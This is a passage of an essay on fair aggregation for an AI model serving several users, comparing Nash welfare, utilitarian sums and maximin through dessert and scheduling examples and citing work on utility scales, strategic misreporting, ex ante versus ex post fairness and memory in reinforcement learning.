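Maximin and rank-based weights depend on knowing who is worst off, and so whether a 3 for Ben is lower than a 4 for Ana. We can't tell this from utilities derived from people's choices. Ana's utilities of 10 for the lemon tart, 4 for the ice cream and 0 for the chocolate cake could just as well be 30, 18 and 10, because the ice cream would still lie 40% of the way from her worst dessert to her best. The two scales differ only in their zero and the size of their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and neither is more accurate.

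The three rules differ in which of these two things they need.

| Rule | Needs a common unit? | Needs a zero point? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | No |
| Nash social welfare | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes |

The sum needs no zero because moving Ana's zero changes every option's total by the same amount. Her unit does matter, since doubling all her numbers doubles her weight. Maximin compares Ana's level with Ben's, so both the unit and the zero have to mean the same thing for everyone. For the product, multiply each user i's utilities by any positive number aᵢ:

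(a₁u₁) × (a₂u₂) × … × (aₙuₙ) = (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ) × (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)

Every option's score changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays as it was.

### How much rests on the zero

Add the same constant c to Ana's and Ben's utilities. The lemon tart moves from (10, 0) to (10 + c, c), and the ice cream from (4, 4) to (4 + c, 4 + c). The tart now has the larger product if

(10 + c) × c > (4 + c)²

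which simplifies to c > 8. For any two users,

(u₁ + c)(u₂ + c) = c² + c(u₁ + u₂) + u₁u₂

The first term is the same for every option, and as c grows the second outweighs the third. Options are then ranked by the sum of the users' utilities, and the original product only breaks ties. With more users, the ranking also approaches the ranking by sum, because log(u + c) is nearly linear in u when c is large.

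Choosing the constant means deciding what to count. If the rest of the dinner is worth 9 to each of them, an assistant that multiplies utilities for dessert alone buys the ice cream, but one that multiplies utilities for the whole meal buys the tart, because its product is 171 and the ice cream's is 169. If the utilities described people's whole lives, the Nash rule would almost always select the same dessert as maximizing the sum.

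Programmers sometimes add such a constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Fan and colleagues, for example, maximise the sum of log(Rᵢ + λ), where Rᵢ is user i's accumulated reward and λ is a positive "smoothing factor". A small λ does little harm, but what counts as small depends on the units. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tart is worth (1, 0) and the ice cream (0.4, 0.4). With λ = 1, the tart scores 2 × 1 = 2 and the ice cream 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, so a programmer who writes log(1 + u) unintentionally gets the utilitarian choice.

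Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero. In the standard model of noisy choices, the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* that adding a constant to every reward therefore leaves these probabilities unchanged, so no amount of comparison data can determine the constant. To use Nash welfare, they pick a constant large enough to make all rewards positive, and they note that a different constant may lead to a different best policy. If a model scores the tart at (5, −5) and the ice cream at (−1, −1), any constant above 5 makes all the rewards positive, but the ice cream has the higher Nash welfare only until the constant reaches 13, after which the tart does.

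The same data do supply a unit of sorts, because the rewards inferred for a user are spaced further apart when that user chooses more consistently. But the spacing measures only how consistently people choose, so adding up these rewards would give extra weight to the more consistent users.

### Harms, and options that all leave someone at zero

With negative utilities, the product can rank losses above gains. Two losses of 5 have a product of 25, which is higher than the 16 for the ice cream. To avoid this, Fan and colleagues consider only policies that leave every user with a total of zero or more.

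The Nash product can't be used directly when an agent has only burdens to hand out, such as an hour of chores. Minimising the product of the users' costs could leave one person with all the chores, because the product is then zero. Maximising it would split the hour evenly, but a larger product is an odd thing to aim for when the numbers are costs. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem, including public decisions such as where to put a landfill. For chores, maximising the product, proportional fairness and a market with equal budgets are no longer equivalent, and there can be several market equilibria with different costs. For public harms, even the usual definition of a group's fair share stops making sense, since a group that picks its own outcome imposes it on everybody else. The paper proposes a rule that first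 converts harms into goods. The rule keeps one of the paper's two fairness guarantees in general, but behaves less well than a market equilibrium in some special cases.

If every option gives at least one user zero, all the products are zero and the rule can't choose, even if one option is better for everyone else. *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings* (Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer, 2017) considers replacing each zero with an infinitesimal amount, smaller than any positive real number. But the choice then depends on the units of each user's ratings again. If the tart and the cake are the only desserts, each scores 10 times an infinitesimal and they tie, but multiplying Ana's ratings by 100 makes the tart win. To avoid this, one of the paper's algorithms gives as many users as possible more than zero and compares products only between options that leave the same users at zero.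 It does not determine whether Ana or Ben should be left at zero.

Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018) deliberately add a sizeable constant to each person's utility in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*. They describe a vote in Durham, North Carolina, on a school, a library, a college and a museum, and suppose the city can afford two of them. Let 51 voters want the school and library, 45 the college and museum, and one voter each of the other four pairs, and let each wanted project be worth 1. Whichever pair the city funds, someone gets nothing, so the product of utilities is always zero. The school and library give the highest total utility, 106, compared with 100 for the school and college. If the city adds 1 to everyone's utility before multiplying, the school and college win easily, and nearly everyone gets one project they want. If it adds 7, the school and library win again.

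To keep the constant meaningful, Fain and colleagues first rescale each person's utilities so that the person's favourite single project is worth 1. The result then doesn't depend on the units people report in, but the rescaling assumes that everyone's favourite project counts the same.

### Choosing a zero for a real assistant

"No service" is probably the easiest zero point to explain. For the household it means no dessert, which works as long as both people like every option at least as much as having none. But a traveller on a badly planned group trip might have preferred to stay at home, and would then have a negative utility.

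Another candidate is the utility each user could get elsewhere. Suppose an hour of the agent's work is worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and a second assistant would give Ana a utility of 1. If t is Ana's share of the hour, the agent maximises the product of the gains, (3t − 1) × 2(1 − t), and gives her 40 minutes instead of the 30 she would get without the second assistant. It gives Ana the 20 minutes that match her fallback and splits the rest equally. Real bargainers would expect this, since whoever has less to gain from a deal can hold out for more. But a public service that gave more help to people who could afford a private alternative would be hard to defend.

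A third possibility is to set each user's zero at the expected value of a random choice, in which each user has an equal chance of picking the outcome. This can change the result even when all the options and ratings stay the same. In the shop with the almond slice, the random choice is worth 5 to each user. With that as the zero, the Nash rule chooses a lottery worth about (5.6, 5.8), instead of the one worth about (5, 6.7) that it chose when the zero was no dessert.

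Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, find none of these candidates for the disagreement point uniquely compelling. They apply the Nash rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, treating the theories as bargainers and using the person's confidence in each theory as the exponent on its term in the Nash product. Moral theories don't actually bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree.

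One of their examples shows what can go wrong if each party's utility is set to zero at its worst available option. A grant-maker is unsure whether to accept a moral theory on which all sentient creatures count or one on which only humans do.

| Proposal | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
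| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Random chemical tests on rats | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiments, the worst outcomes are 10 under the first theory and 0 under the second, and gains are measured from these zero points. With equal confidence in both theories, eradicating the disease has the largest product of gains, 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the experiments lowers the first theory's zero point from 10 to −50. The cash transfers then have the largest product, 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease, although nobody would seriously consider funding the experiments. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring dominated options when setting the zero points.

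The sum has a similar problem when its units depend on the options. A common method rescales each party's utilities to run from 0 to 1. The disease project then beats the cash transfers by 1.4 to 1 when the experiments are left out, but loses by about 1.83 to 1.86 when they are included. The same remedy works for both rules, so this example doesn't favour either.

Another of their objections applies to the Nash rule but not to a sum of utilities with fixed units. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about which dessert to have and which film to watch, and Ana cares far more about the dessert and Ben about the film. If their assistant applies the Nash rule to each choice separately, setting each person's utility for their worst option to zero, it tosses a coin for each. If it considers both choices together, it gives Ana her dessert and Ben his film. A sum with fixed units produces that compromise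 in both cases. Since no assistant can consider all its future decisions at once, somebody has to decide which ones to group together, and under the Nash rule that affects who gets what.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of adding utilities. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question. Their complaint about where to set the zero has less force for an assistant, because Ana and Ben, unlike moral theories, can go elsewhere or go without. But a designer still has to choose which of these alternatives sets the zero, and each produces a different division.

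### Units on which adding and maximin agree

Even if nobody knows the right units for comparing users' utilities, there are units in which a utilitarian and an egalitarian would choose the same outcome, and that outcome is the Nash solution. This holds provided that each user has a zero point, the agent may use lotteries, and some outcome gives everyone a positive utility.

The proof uses the same rescaling as Nash's own. Divide each user's utilities by what that user gets in u*, the outcome with the largest product, so that u* becomes (1, 1, …, 1). For every other feasible outcome v, the proportional-fairness condition then reads

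v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≤ n

So no outcome has a larger sum than u*, whose sum is n. No outcome has a larger minimum either, because if everyone had more than 1, the sum would exceed n.

The converse also requires that everyone gets the same utility. Suppose that in some units an outcome has the largest sum and gives each of the n users utility k. Then no feasible v has a sum above nk, and dividing by k gives the proportional-fairness condition, which only the Nash solution satisfies. If the users' utilities are unequal, an outcome can have both the largest sum and the largest minimum in some units without being the Nash solution.

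In the shop with the almond slice, the Nash lottery is worth 5 to Ana and 6.67 to Ben. Dividing each person's utilities by these values gives (2, 0) for the tart and (0.8, 1.2) for the almond slice. The rescaled utilities sum to 2 for both options and for any lottery between them, so maximizing the sum doesn't favor the Nash lottery over the tart. Maximin selects the Nash lottery, which gives each person 1.

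The theorem makes the Nash solution an attractive default for people who think nothing determines the units. It won't persuade a utilitarian who thinks something does, because the units in the proof are chosen to fit the answer. If an hour of the agent's work really benefits Ana 150 times as much as Ben, units in which it benefits them equally are wrong.

### What a logarithm claims

Utilitarians can accept taking the logarithm of each user's share of the agent's time, as for data rates, if each doubling of the share adds the same amount to that user's welfare. This assumption needs evidence, and it is surely false near zero, because the logarithm falls without limit there, while getting none of the agent's time is not infinitely bad. If the utilities already measure welfare, taking their logarithms counts diminishing returns twice.

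Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a related argument about a donor who is torn between a charity for people and one for animals. Many such donors want to split the money. Adding utilities can justify a split if the charities have diminishing returns, meaning that each further pound does less good. The Nash rule can justify one even without diminishing returns, but it then ranks the split equally with a weighted coin toss that sends the whole sum to one charity. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would see the two as equally good. They take this to suggest that the appeal of splitting, if it is sound, comes from diminishing returns, which the utilities should reflect.

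A defender of the product can reply that the logarithm isn't a theory of welfare. Nakamura and Kaneko derived it without comparing units of utility between people, and their derivation holds whatever shape anyone's welfare has. This reply is consistent, but it means the rule can't take into account that one person's need is greater than another's. Suppose Ana needs the agent's hour to appeal a denial of medical treatment, while Ben wants nicer slides. If the benefit grows steadily with time for both, the Nash rule gives each of them 30 minutes. A designer can favor Ana by giving her a larger exponent, but that requires comparing their needs.

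Most people would make that comparison without hesitation. Users' utilities therefore seem comparable in some cases, though probably nobody can compare them finely enough to rank a lemon tart for Ana against a chocolate cake for Ben.

### Users who misreport

Even if comparisons make sense, an agent has to learn utilities from people who may gain by misstating them. If the agent maximizes the sum of ratings, Ana can gain by multiplying all of hers by the same large number. This doesn't help her if the agent maximizes the product, unless the program adds a smoothing constant to each rating. With a constant of 3, the honest scores are 39 for the tart and 49 for the ice cream. If Ana multiplies her ratings by 100, the scores become 3,009 and 2,821, so the agent chooses the tart, which she prefers.

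Under the product in its pure form, Ana can gain from lies other than understating a single dessert. She can invent a second assistant to raise her zero, or she can free-ride. Suppose both users rate pizza at 4, and dessert adds either (4, 1) or (1, 4). The totals are (8, 5) and (5, 8), which tie. If Ana claims that pizza is worth only 1 to her, the reported totals become (5, 5) and (2, 8), and she gets her dessert as compensation for a pizza she enjoyed. Freeman and colleagues see no general cure, since a user who does this looks exactly like one who is unhappy. In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) also found free-riding largely unavoidable when voters decide several issues together, but risky for the person who tries it. Ana, for example, may lose the pizza if Ben turns out to be lukewarm about it.

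*Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) applies a weaker test to the division of indivisible items. A lie is obviously profitable if its best case is better than the best case of honesty, or its worst case is better than honesty's worst case. A person can spot such a lie without predicting what others will report. Every method that always maximises the product of utilities is open to these lies, even with three people and four items, but a method that maximises their sum can avoid them.

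A designer can remove the incentive to lie by wasting some of the shared resource. According to *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2023), a method called partial allocation does this but loses efficiency. It gives each user only a fraction of their Nash share, and the fraction is smaller the more that user's presence reduces the others' utilities. In the divided hour, Ana and Ben would get 15 minutes each and the agent would be idle for the other 30. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) reports that the resulting Nash welfare is always within a factor of about 2.718 of the optimum.

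The same problem arises when language models are trained on people's feedback. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that existing methods based on the sum and on maximin reward some lies. In their example for the sum, two people rate answers on two features. The first cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Answer A has ½ of each feature, and answer B has ¾ of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both people rate honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's ¾. If the first person pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as she likes feature 1, A's total drops to ½, so B wins and her true utility rises from ½ to ¾.

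They did not test the product. In this example, the same lie would give both answers a product of zero, so the tie-break would decide whether the liar got their way.

A single rater who lies can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case in which all but one of the raters want answer A. The last rater slightly prefers B, which also has a large amount of a feature nobody cares about. This rater claims to care intensely about that feature, which makes B win and reduces average utility almost to zero.

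Ruling out lies completely can also reduce average utility. With k raters, any method under which honesty is always best can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average. The reason is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a voting method that never rewards lying must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among methods of these kinds. Following one rater may give that person their favourite answer and everyone else almost nothing, even when another answer was a close second choice for all.

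The proposed compromise estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median across raters. Someone already above the median can't move it by exaggerating further. If the model can adjust every feature independently, raters gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best average as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. This may suit a company with thousands of raters, but it doesn't help a household of two.

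### What would settle the matter in practice

More data on users' choices won't put their utilities in common units, because each person's choices only compare that person's own options. Giving everyone the same number of points to divide among the options doesn't solve this either, since it assumes that the same amount is at stake for each person. The units have to come from a measure that the users accept as meaning the same for all of them, such as hours of work saved or the urgency categories that hospitals use. If such a measure exists, the case for refusing to compare utilities is weak. If none exists but everyone agrees on what "no service" means, an agent can still rank options by the product of users' gains over no service, but not by their sum.

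A designer can also check whether the missing numbers matter by trying a plausible range of units for the sum and a plausible range of zeros for the product. For an hour worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben, the sum's answer reverses if Ben's true benefit, on the same scale as Ana's, is more than 3, so better measurement would be worthwhile. In the dessert example, no choice of units makes the sum select the ice cream, and the product selects it unless the shared zero is off by more than 8, nearly the whole range of the ratings. Better measurements would not make the two rules agree in that case, and the household would have to decide which one it considers fair.

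## Whether fairness should hold before or after chance has decided

If Ana and Ben toss a coin between the tart and the cake, each gets 5 on average, while the ice cream would give each of them 4 for certain. They should toss the coin if fairness is about their prospects before the toss. But if it is about what they end up with, either result is bad because one of them gets nothing.

A designer who has settled on Nash social welfare (NSW) therefore still has to choose between two objectives:

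- **Welfare of expectations**, NSW(E[u]). Average each user's utility over chance, then take the geometric mean. The toss scores 5 and the ice cream 4.
- **Expected welfare**, E[NSW(u)]. Take the geometric mean for each possible result, then average over chance. The toss scores 0 and the ice cream 4.

Economists call the two standpoints ex ante and ex post. Machine-learning researchers call the corresponding objectives "scalarised expected returns" and "expected scalarised returns". The two objectives are equal when users' returns are combined in a weighted sum, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations.

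### How far apart the two objectives can be

The geometric mean is concave: its value halfway between two utility vectors is never lower than the average of its values at the two. For any concave welfare function W, Jensen's inequality says that

E[W(u)] ≤ W(E[u])

A policy with high expected welfare therefore also has high welfare of expectations, but the reverse is not always true, and the coin toss is a counterexample.

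When outcomes are certain, the assistant makes the same choice whether it maximises the product of users' utilities, the product's root or its logarithm. The choice of formula matters once the assistant averages these scores over chance. Suppose a lottery gives two users utilities of (9, 9) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and the alternative is a certain (6, 6). Both users prefer the certain option, because each expects only 5 from the lottery. But the lottery's average product is 41 and the certain option's is 36, so an assistant that maximised the expected product would choose the lottery. This can happen because the product of two utilities isn't concave, so Jensen's inequality doesn't guarantee that a lottery scores no higher than its expected utilities would if they were certain. The average geometric mean favours the certain option, 6 to 5. The average sum of logarithms does too,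 and it penalises the risk more, rating the lottery the same as a certain (3, 3).

Fan and colleagues maximise expected Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the users' rewards in each episode, averaged over episodes. In their example, one policy gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives both slightly less than 0.5. The first policy scores higher if Nash welfare is calculated from each user's expected reward, even though the Nash welfare of every episode is zero. Fan and colleagues chose expected welfare so that a policy that is unfair in every episode would not count as fair because it is fair on average. This choice also makes the agent's task computationally much harder.

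In this example the users give up almost nothing for certainty, but they can lose much more. Both results of the dessert toss score zero, so expected welfare ranks the toss below any certain outcome that gives both users something. An assistant maximizing expected welfare would buy a stale biscuit worth (0.1, 0.1), even though the toss has an expected value of 5 for each user. The effect is weaker when the loser gets something. If the desserts were worth (10, 1) and (1, 10), the toss would have an expected welfare of about 3.2, and the assistant would turn it down for a certain (4, 4) but not for a certain (3, 3).

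### The objection from coherence

Suppose a parent has one toy that two children want equally, and would rather toss a coin than hand it to either child. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* traces such examples to the economists Peter Diamond and Mark Machina, and proves that even very weak requirements of fairness before chance has decided conflict with the independence axiom, under which a lottery can't be better than every outcome it might lead to.

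Welfare of expectations ranks the dessert toss above buying either dessert outright, so an assistant that rescores its options after each toss would never buy dessert. If the coin lands on the tart, buying the tart scores 0 and tossing again scores 5, so the assistant tosses again. The same happens after every toss. To avoid this, the assistant has to take into account that Ben has already had his chance.

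Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, accepts the conflict and rejects the axiom. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups Nash bargaining with other methods that maximise a geometric average, and defends them with a story about a married couple who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. The story has no utilities, but these fit it:

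| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Boston | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.6 | 18.9 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 9.2 | 18.4 |

If California were impossible, the couple would choose Boston. But when California has an 80% chance, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already expects to do very well. This violates independence, under which the 80% chance of California should not affect the choice between the other two cities, since both plans include it.

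The standard objection is that someone could take money from the couple by exploiting their inconsistency. Before they hear about the job, they would pay a little to replace the Boston plan with the Atlanta plan. If the offer then fails to arrive, Boston scores 12 and Atlanta 9, so they would pay again to switch back, and would have paid twice to end up with their original plan. Arguments of this kind are the usual defence of independence. Gustafsson writes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that they aim to show that anyone who violates the axiom would, in some sequence of choices, have to act against their own preferences.

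Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the second trade. They chose a policy for both cases, and Atlanta was Alice's share of it. When the offer fails to arrive, they don't renegotiate as if California had never been possible. Garrabrant extends this to cases where the couple never agreed on a plan. If they had counted on California and the employer withdrew the offer overnight, they could still ask what they would have agreed on beforehand, and go to Atlanta.

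The reply does stop the couple from losing money. The charge that they would lose money assumes that people carry out their plans and that, at each point, they consider only what is still possible. Garrabrant keeps the first assumption and gives up the second. This is demanding for Bob, who has to accept the worse city because of a job he didn't get.

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, used lottery tickets to test whether people would stick to such a policy. Ten tickets were red and ten were blue, and one of the twenty would win a prize. One recipient already held all the red tickets, without having earned them, and the participant divided the blue ones between the two recipients. Most participants gave all the blue tickets to the other recipient, which equalised the chances. After learning that the winning ticket was blue, most wanted to divide the blue tickets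 equally. This change raises the first recipient's chance of winning, calculated before the draw, from 50% to 75%.

The most common pattern was to choose what was fair before the draw and then switch to what was fair after it. These participants did not seem to regard the switch as a lapse. They were more likely than others to want to keep the option of revising their choice, and many included the later equal split when asked to plan ahead. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude, though a clear majority does not hold it, is to apply a simple rule and equalise whatever chances remain. An assistant that followed a fair policy exactly could therefore look unfair to some users once they knew who had lost.

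### Compensation and finer descriptions

Some of Garrabrant's critics say the couple have a better plan, which is to move to Boston if the job falls through and have Bob compensate Alice. If he can give up 2 units of utility to raise hers by 2, both end up with 4 instead of the 3 they would get in Atlanta. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can do this should maximise the sum, and says the example involves a large decision because compensation may then be impossible. Desserts are small enough that Ana could probably compensate Ben, but an assistant that allocates hospital appointments among strangers usually has no way to arrange compensation.

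Others think the outcomes need a finer description. "Atlanta after Bob had a good chance of California" could count as a different outcome from "Atlanta". One utility function could then rank Atlanta above Boston in the first case and below it in the second, without violating independence. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits expected utility theory under some such description, since a utility function should represent everything the agent cares about. He notes that others, including Lara Buchak, object to redescribing outcomes like this.

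Finer descriptions weaken the objection more than they support it. If the axiom permits any behaviour, it also permits tossing a fair coin. They also don't restore Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities. Suppose Ben gets nothing, and doesn't care whether he lost a fair toss or the assistant simply chose the tart. If Ana doesn't care either, Harsanyi's third premise requires the assistant to treat the two cases as equally good, however differently it describes them.

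### Sequences of choices that are worse for everyone

The best argument so far for welfare of expectations is that it never selects an option when another would give every user a higher expected utility. Expected welfare sometimes does, as when it rules out the coin toss. But this advantage can disappear when an agent makes its choices one at a time. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows this for rules that add up f(u) over all users, where f rises more and more slowly as u grows. Proportional fairness is the case in which f is the logarithm.

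In a dessert version of his argument, chance decides which of two shops is open, each with probability one half. Both sell ice cream worth (4, 4). The first also sells a tart worth (7, 2), and the second a cake worth (2, 7). The assistant chooses after it arrives. By then no uncertainty remains, so it compares a product of 16 with one of 14 and buys the ice cream in either shop. These are the expected utilities of the four possible plans before anyone knows which shop is open:

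| In the first shop | In the second shop | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | Ice cream | 4 | 4 |
| Tart | Ice cream | 5.5 | 3 |
| Ice cream | Cake | 3 | 5.5 |
| Tart | Cake | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The assistant follows the first plan, although both users would do better under the last. No outcome here leaves anyone at zero, so the problem doesn't depend on the product being zero whenever one user gets zero. Gustafsson proves that the problem arises for every f of this kind. An assistant that maximised the sum would buy the tart or the cake, for a total of 9 rather than 8, and both users would expect 4.5.

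The obvious fix, which Garrabrant proposes, is to choose the plan before the uncertainty resolves and then keep to it. Scored at that point, the last plan has a product of 20.25 and the first has 16. One of Gustafsson's two objections is that the starting point is arbitrary. Someone could always describe the situation as beginning earlier, with different chances still open, and a different plan might then come out best. Going back to the beginning of time doesn't help, because it is doubtful that people who might never have lived had expectations then.

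His other objection is that, in the first shop, the assistant would knowingly take Ben from 4 down to 2 to bring Ana from 4 up to 7, because of a cake in a shop that turned out to be closed. Anyone who likes the rule because it favours the worse-off will find this strange, since Ben is the worse-off user in the only situation still possible.

The objection about starting points is weaker for a household assistant than for a moral theory, because Ana and Ben began using the assistant on a particular day and could agree then that it should plan ahead. The objection is harder to answer when users join and leave, or when several agents act for the same people. If a different agent handled each shop and started planning only when it arrived there, both agents would buy the ice cream.

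### Two AIs that would refuse to merge

An older example comes from Wei Dai's posts on how AI systems with different goals might cooperate. Companies can trade or merge, and *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) suggests that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies. Two AIs could merge by creating a third that acts for both. A later post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), describes a case in which the third AI can't simply add up the first two AIs' utilities.

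Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a destructive war or take half the universe each. Suppose also that a merged AI could reach the paperclip goal with probability 0.90 or the staple goal with probability 0.89. If it maximised the sum of their expected utilities, it would always make paperclips. The staple AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. Dai argues that it should agree only if the merger gave it close to a 50% chance of success, although its prospects in a war presumably matter too.

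Welfare of expectations, which multiplies the two AIs' expected utilities, solves the problem. If the merged AI pursues paperclips with probability q, the product is 0.90q × 0.89(1 − q), which is highest at q = ½. Each original AI then has about a 45% chance of getting what it wants. Expected welfare, which multiplies the utilities within each possible future and then averages the results, can't distinguish the coin toss from the war. Every possible future leaves at least one AI with zero utility, so both options score zero.

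One reply is that the AIs could toss the coin before they merge, then build an AI with the winner's goal. That AI would have an ordinary utility function and no preference for randomizing. This works if both AIs can trust the coin and neither can back out, but the loser would have a strong reason to try. The AIs would also still need a way to set the coin's odds, which the Nash rule provides.

In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each of them, and trying a combination uses up money worth 2. Separately, each would try its own guess and expect 2.7. An AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe alone, so both would refuse to merge into one. An assistant whose users disagree about the odds faces the same difficulty, because it has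 to decide whose probabilities to use in calculating the users' expected utilities before it can multiply them.

### One-off and repeated choices

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* recommends applying the welfare function to expected outcomes when the same people use a policy many times and their gains add up. When the policy runs only a few times, or serves a different person each time, it recommends applying the function to each final outcome and then averaging. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of a daily commute, where arriving late on some days is acceptable because early arrivals on other days make up for it. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who will undergo treatment only once, so a good average result doesn't make up for a bad one.

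Both objectives also favor the coin toss if the choice is repeated enough times. Suppose the household tosses a coin every week, and welfare is the geometric mean of Ana's and Ben's total utilities at the end. After three weeks, the expected welfare of tossing is about 10.6, against 12 for always buying ice cream. After four weeks it is about 16.2 against 16, and after a year about 257 against 208. Over a year, even a designer who judges only actual results should let the assistant toss coins, provided that a good dessert in March makes up for none in February.

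Sometimes later gains can't make up for earlier harm. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who share three tasks involving a toxic substance. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill, plus random variation. The risk rises steeply around a daily dose of 25, and also around a total of 400 over a thirty-day month.

If the most skilled worker always takes the most toxic task, everyone's average daily dose stays below 25, but that worker receives about 525 over the month. To keep the total below 400, someone else must do the task on at least nine days, and the next most skilled worker would receive about 28 on each of those days. Limiting only daily doses therefore allows too much exposure over the month, while a schedule based only on monthly totals can harm someone in a single day. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods handle one timescale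 at a time, but a responsible employer has to monitor all of them.

Timescales don't determine how an agent should make a one-off choice that matters a great deal. Suppose an agent has a single place on a course that both Ana and Ben want. Expected Nash welfare is zero whether the agent tosses a coin or gives the place to Ana, because one of them always gets nothing. Nearly everyone would toss the coin, so a fair chance seems to be worth something even to the person who loses.

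When a compromise exists, the question is how much each user should give up to ensure that nobody ends up with nothing. If Ana and Ben both understand the odds and want to toss a coin for dessert, overruling them is hard to defend, because utilities based on their choices between lotteries already reflect how much they dislike risk. The case for a guaranteed (4, 4) is stronger when the users never agreed to the gamble, or when the loser would be left without something people need.

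## Whether an agent can be fair over time, and at what cost in computation

Ana and Ben can avoid both the coin toss and the ice cream by taking turns. If the assistant buys the lemon tart this week and the chocolate cake next week, each of them has received 10 after two weeks, compared with 8 from two weeks of ice cream. Because their totals are equal in both cases, these are also the geometric means. Tossing a coin every week gives an average geometric mean of only 5, because half the time the same person wins twice and the other gets nothing.

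But the assistant can take turns only if it keeps track of whose turn it is. A stationary policy depends only on the present state, which is the same every week here because the shop always sells the same three desserts. So the policy must choose each dessert with the same probability in both weeks, and no set of probabilities gives an average score above 8.

### Why the past affects the best choice

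Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γV(s′)

V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, r(s, a) is the reward for action a, and s′ is the state that follows. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The equation lets an algorithm work backwards from the last decision, because the best plan from any state onwards doesn't depend on how the agent got there. This holds for a weighted sum, because what Ana and Ben have already received adds the same amount to every option.

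When the objective is the product of the users' totals, the state alone doesn't determine what to buy. Even if the shop is the same each time, the best choice depends on what each user has already had. If Ana had the tart last week, the totals are (10, 0). Another tart would make them (20, 0), ice cream (14, 4) and the cake (10, 10), so the cake gives the largest product. If Ben had the cake last week, the tart is best, and with no history, the ice cream is best.

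One fix is to include each user's running total in the state, so that an algorithm can work backwards again. If the totals are whole numbers from 0 to 100, this multiplies the number of states by about 10,000 for two users, which a computer can easily handle, and by about 10.5 billion for five.

Fan and colleagues give an example in which a stationary policy performs worse as the number of users grows. First, a randomly chosen user out of n receives a reward of 1. The agent then reaches the same state whoever was picked. There it chooses one user to leave out, and everyone else receives 1. If it leaves out the user who already has a reward, everyone ends up with 1, and Nash social welfare is 1. Otherwise, the user left out ends up with nothing, and welfare is 0.

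An agent with a memory always leaves out the right user and scores 1. Suppose instead that a stationary policy leaves out user i with probability pᵢ. Chance picked that user with probability 1/n, so the expected welfare is

p₁/n + p₂/n + … + pₙ/n = 1/n

With 100 users, every stationary policy scores 0.01.

The gap depends on scoring each outcome after the random events are resolved, as Fan and colleagues do. Suppose the agent instead multiplied the users' expected utilities and chose at random which user to leave out in the second step. Each user would expect 1/n from the first step and 1 − 1/n from the second, for a total of 1, and the policy would get a perfect score without any memory. More generally, an agent scored only on expected totals can often randomise instead of using memory.

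### Fairness every week or over the whole year

Taking turns looks fair only over more than one week. If the household scores each week separately, the assistant buys ice cream every week, because either of the other desserts leaves somebody with nothing that week. The geometric mean of each person's total for the year is never lower than the sum of the weekly geometric means, so an agent that scores well every week also does well over the year. The converse doesn't hold, since an agent can score 0 every week and still have a high score for the year.

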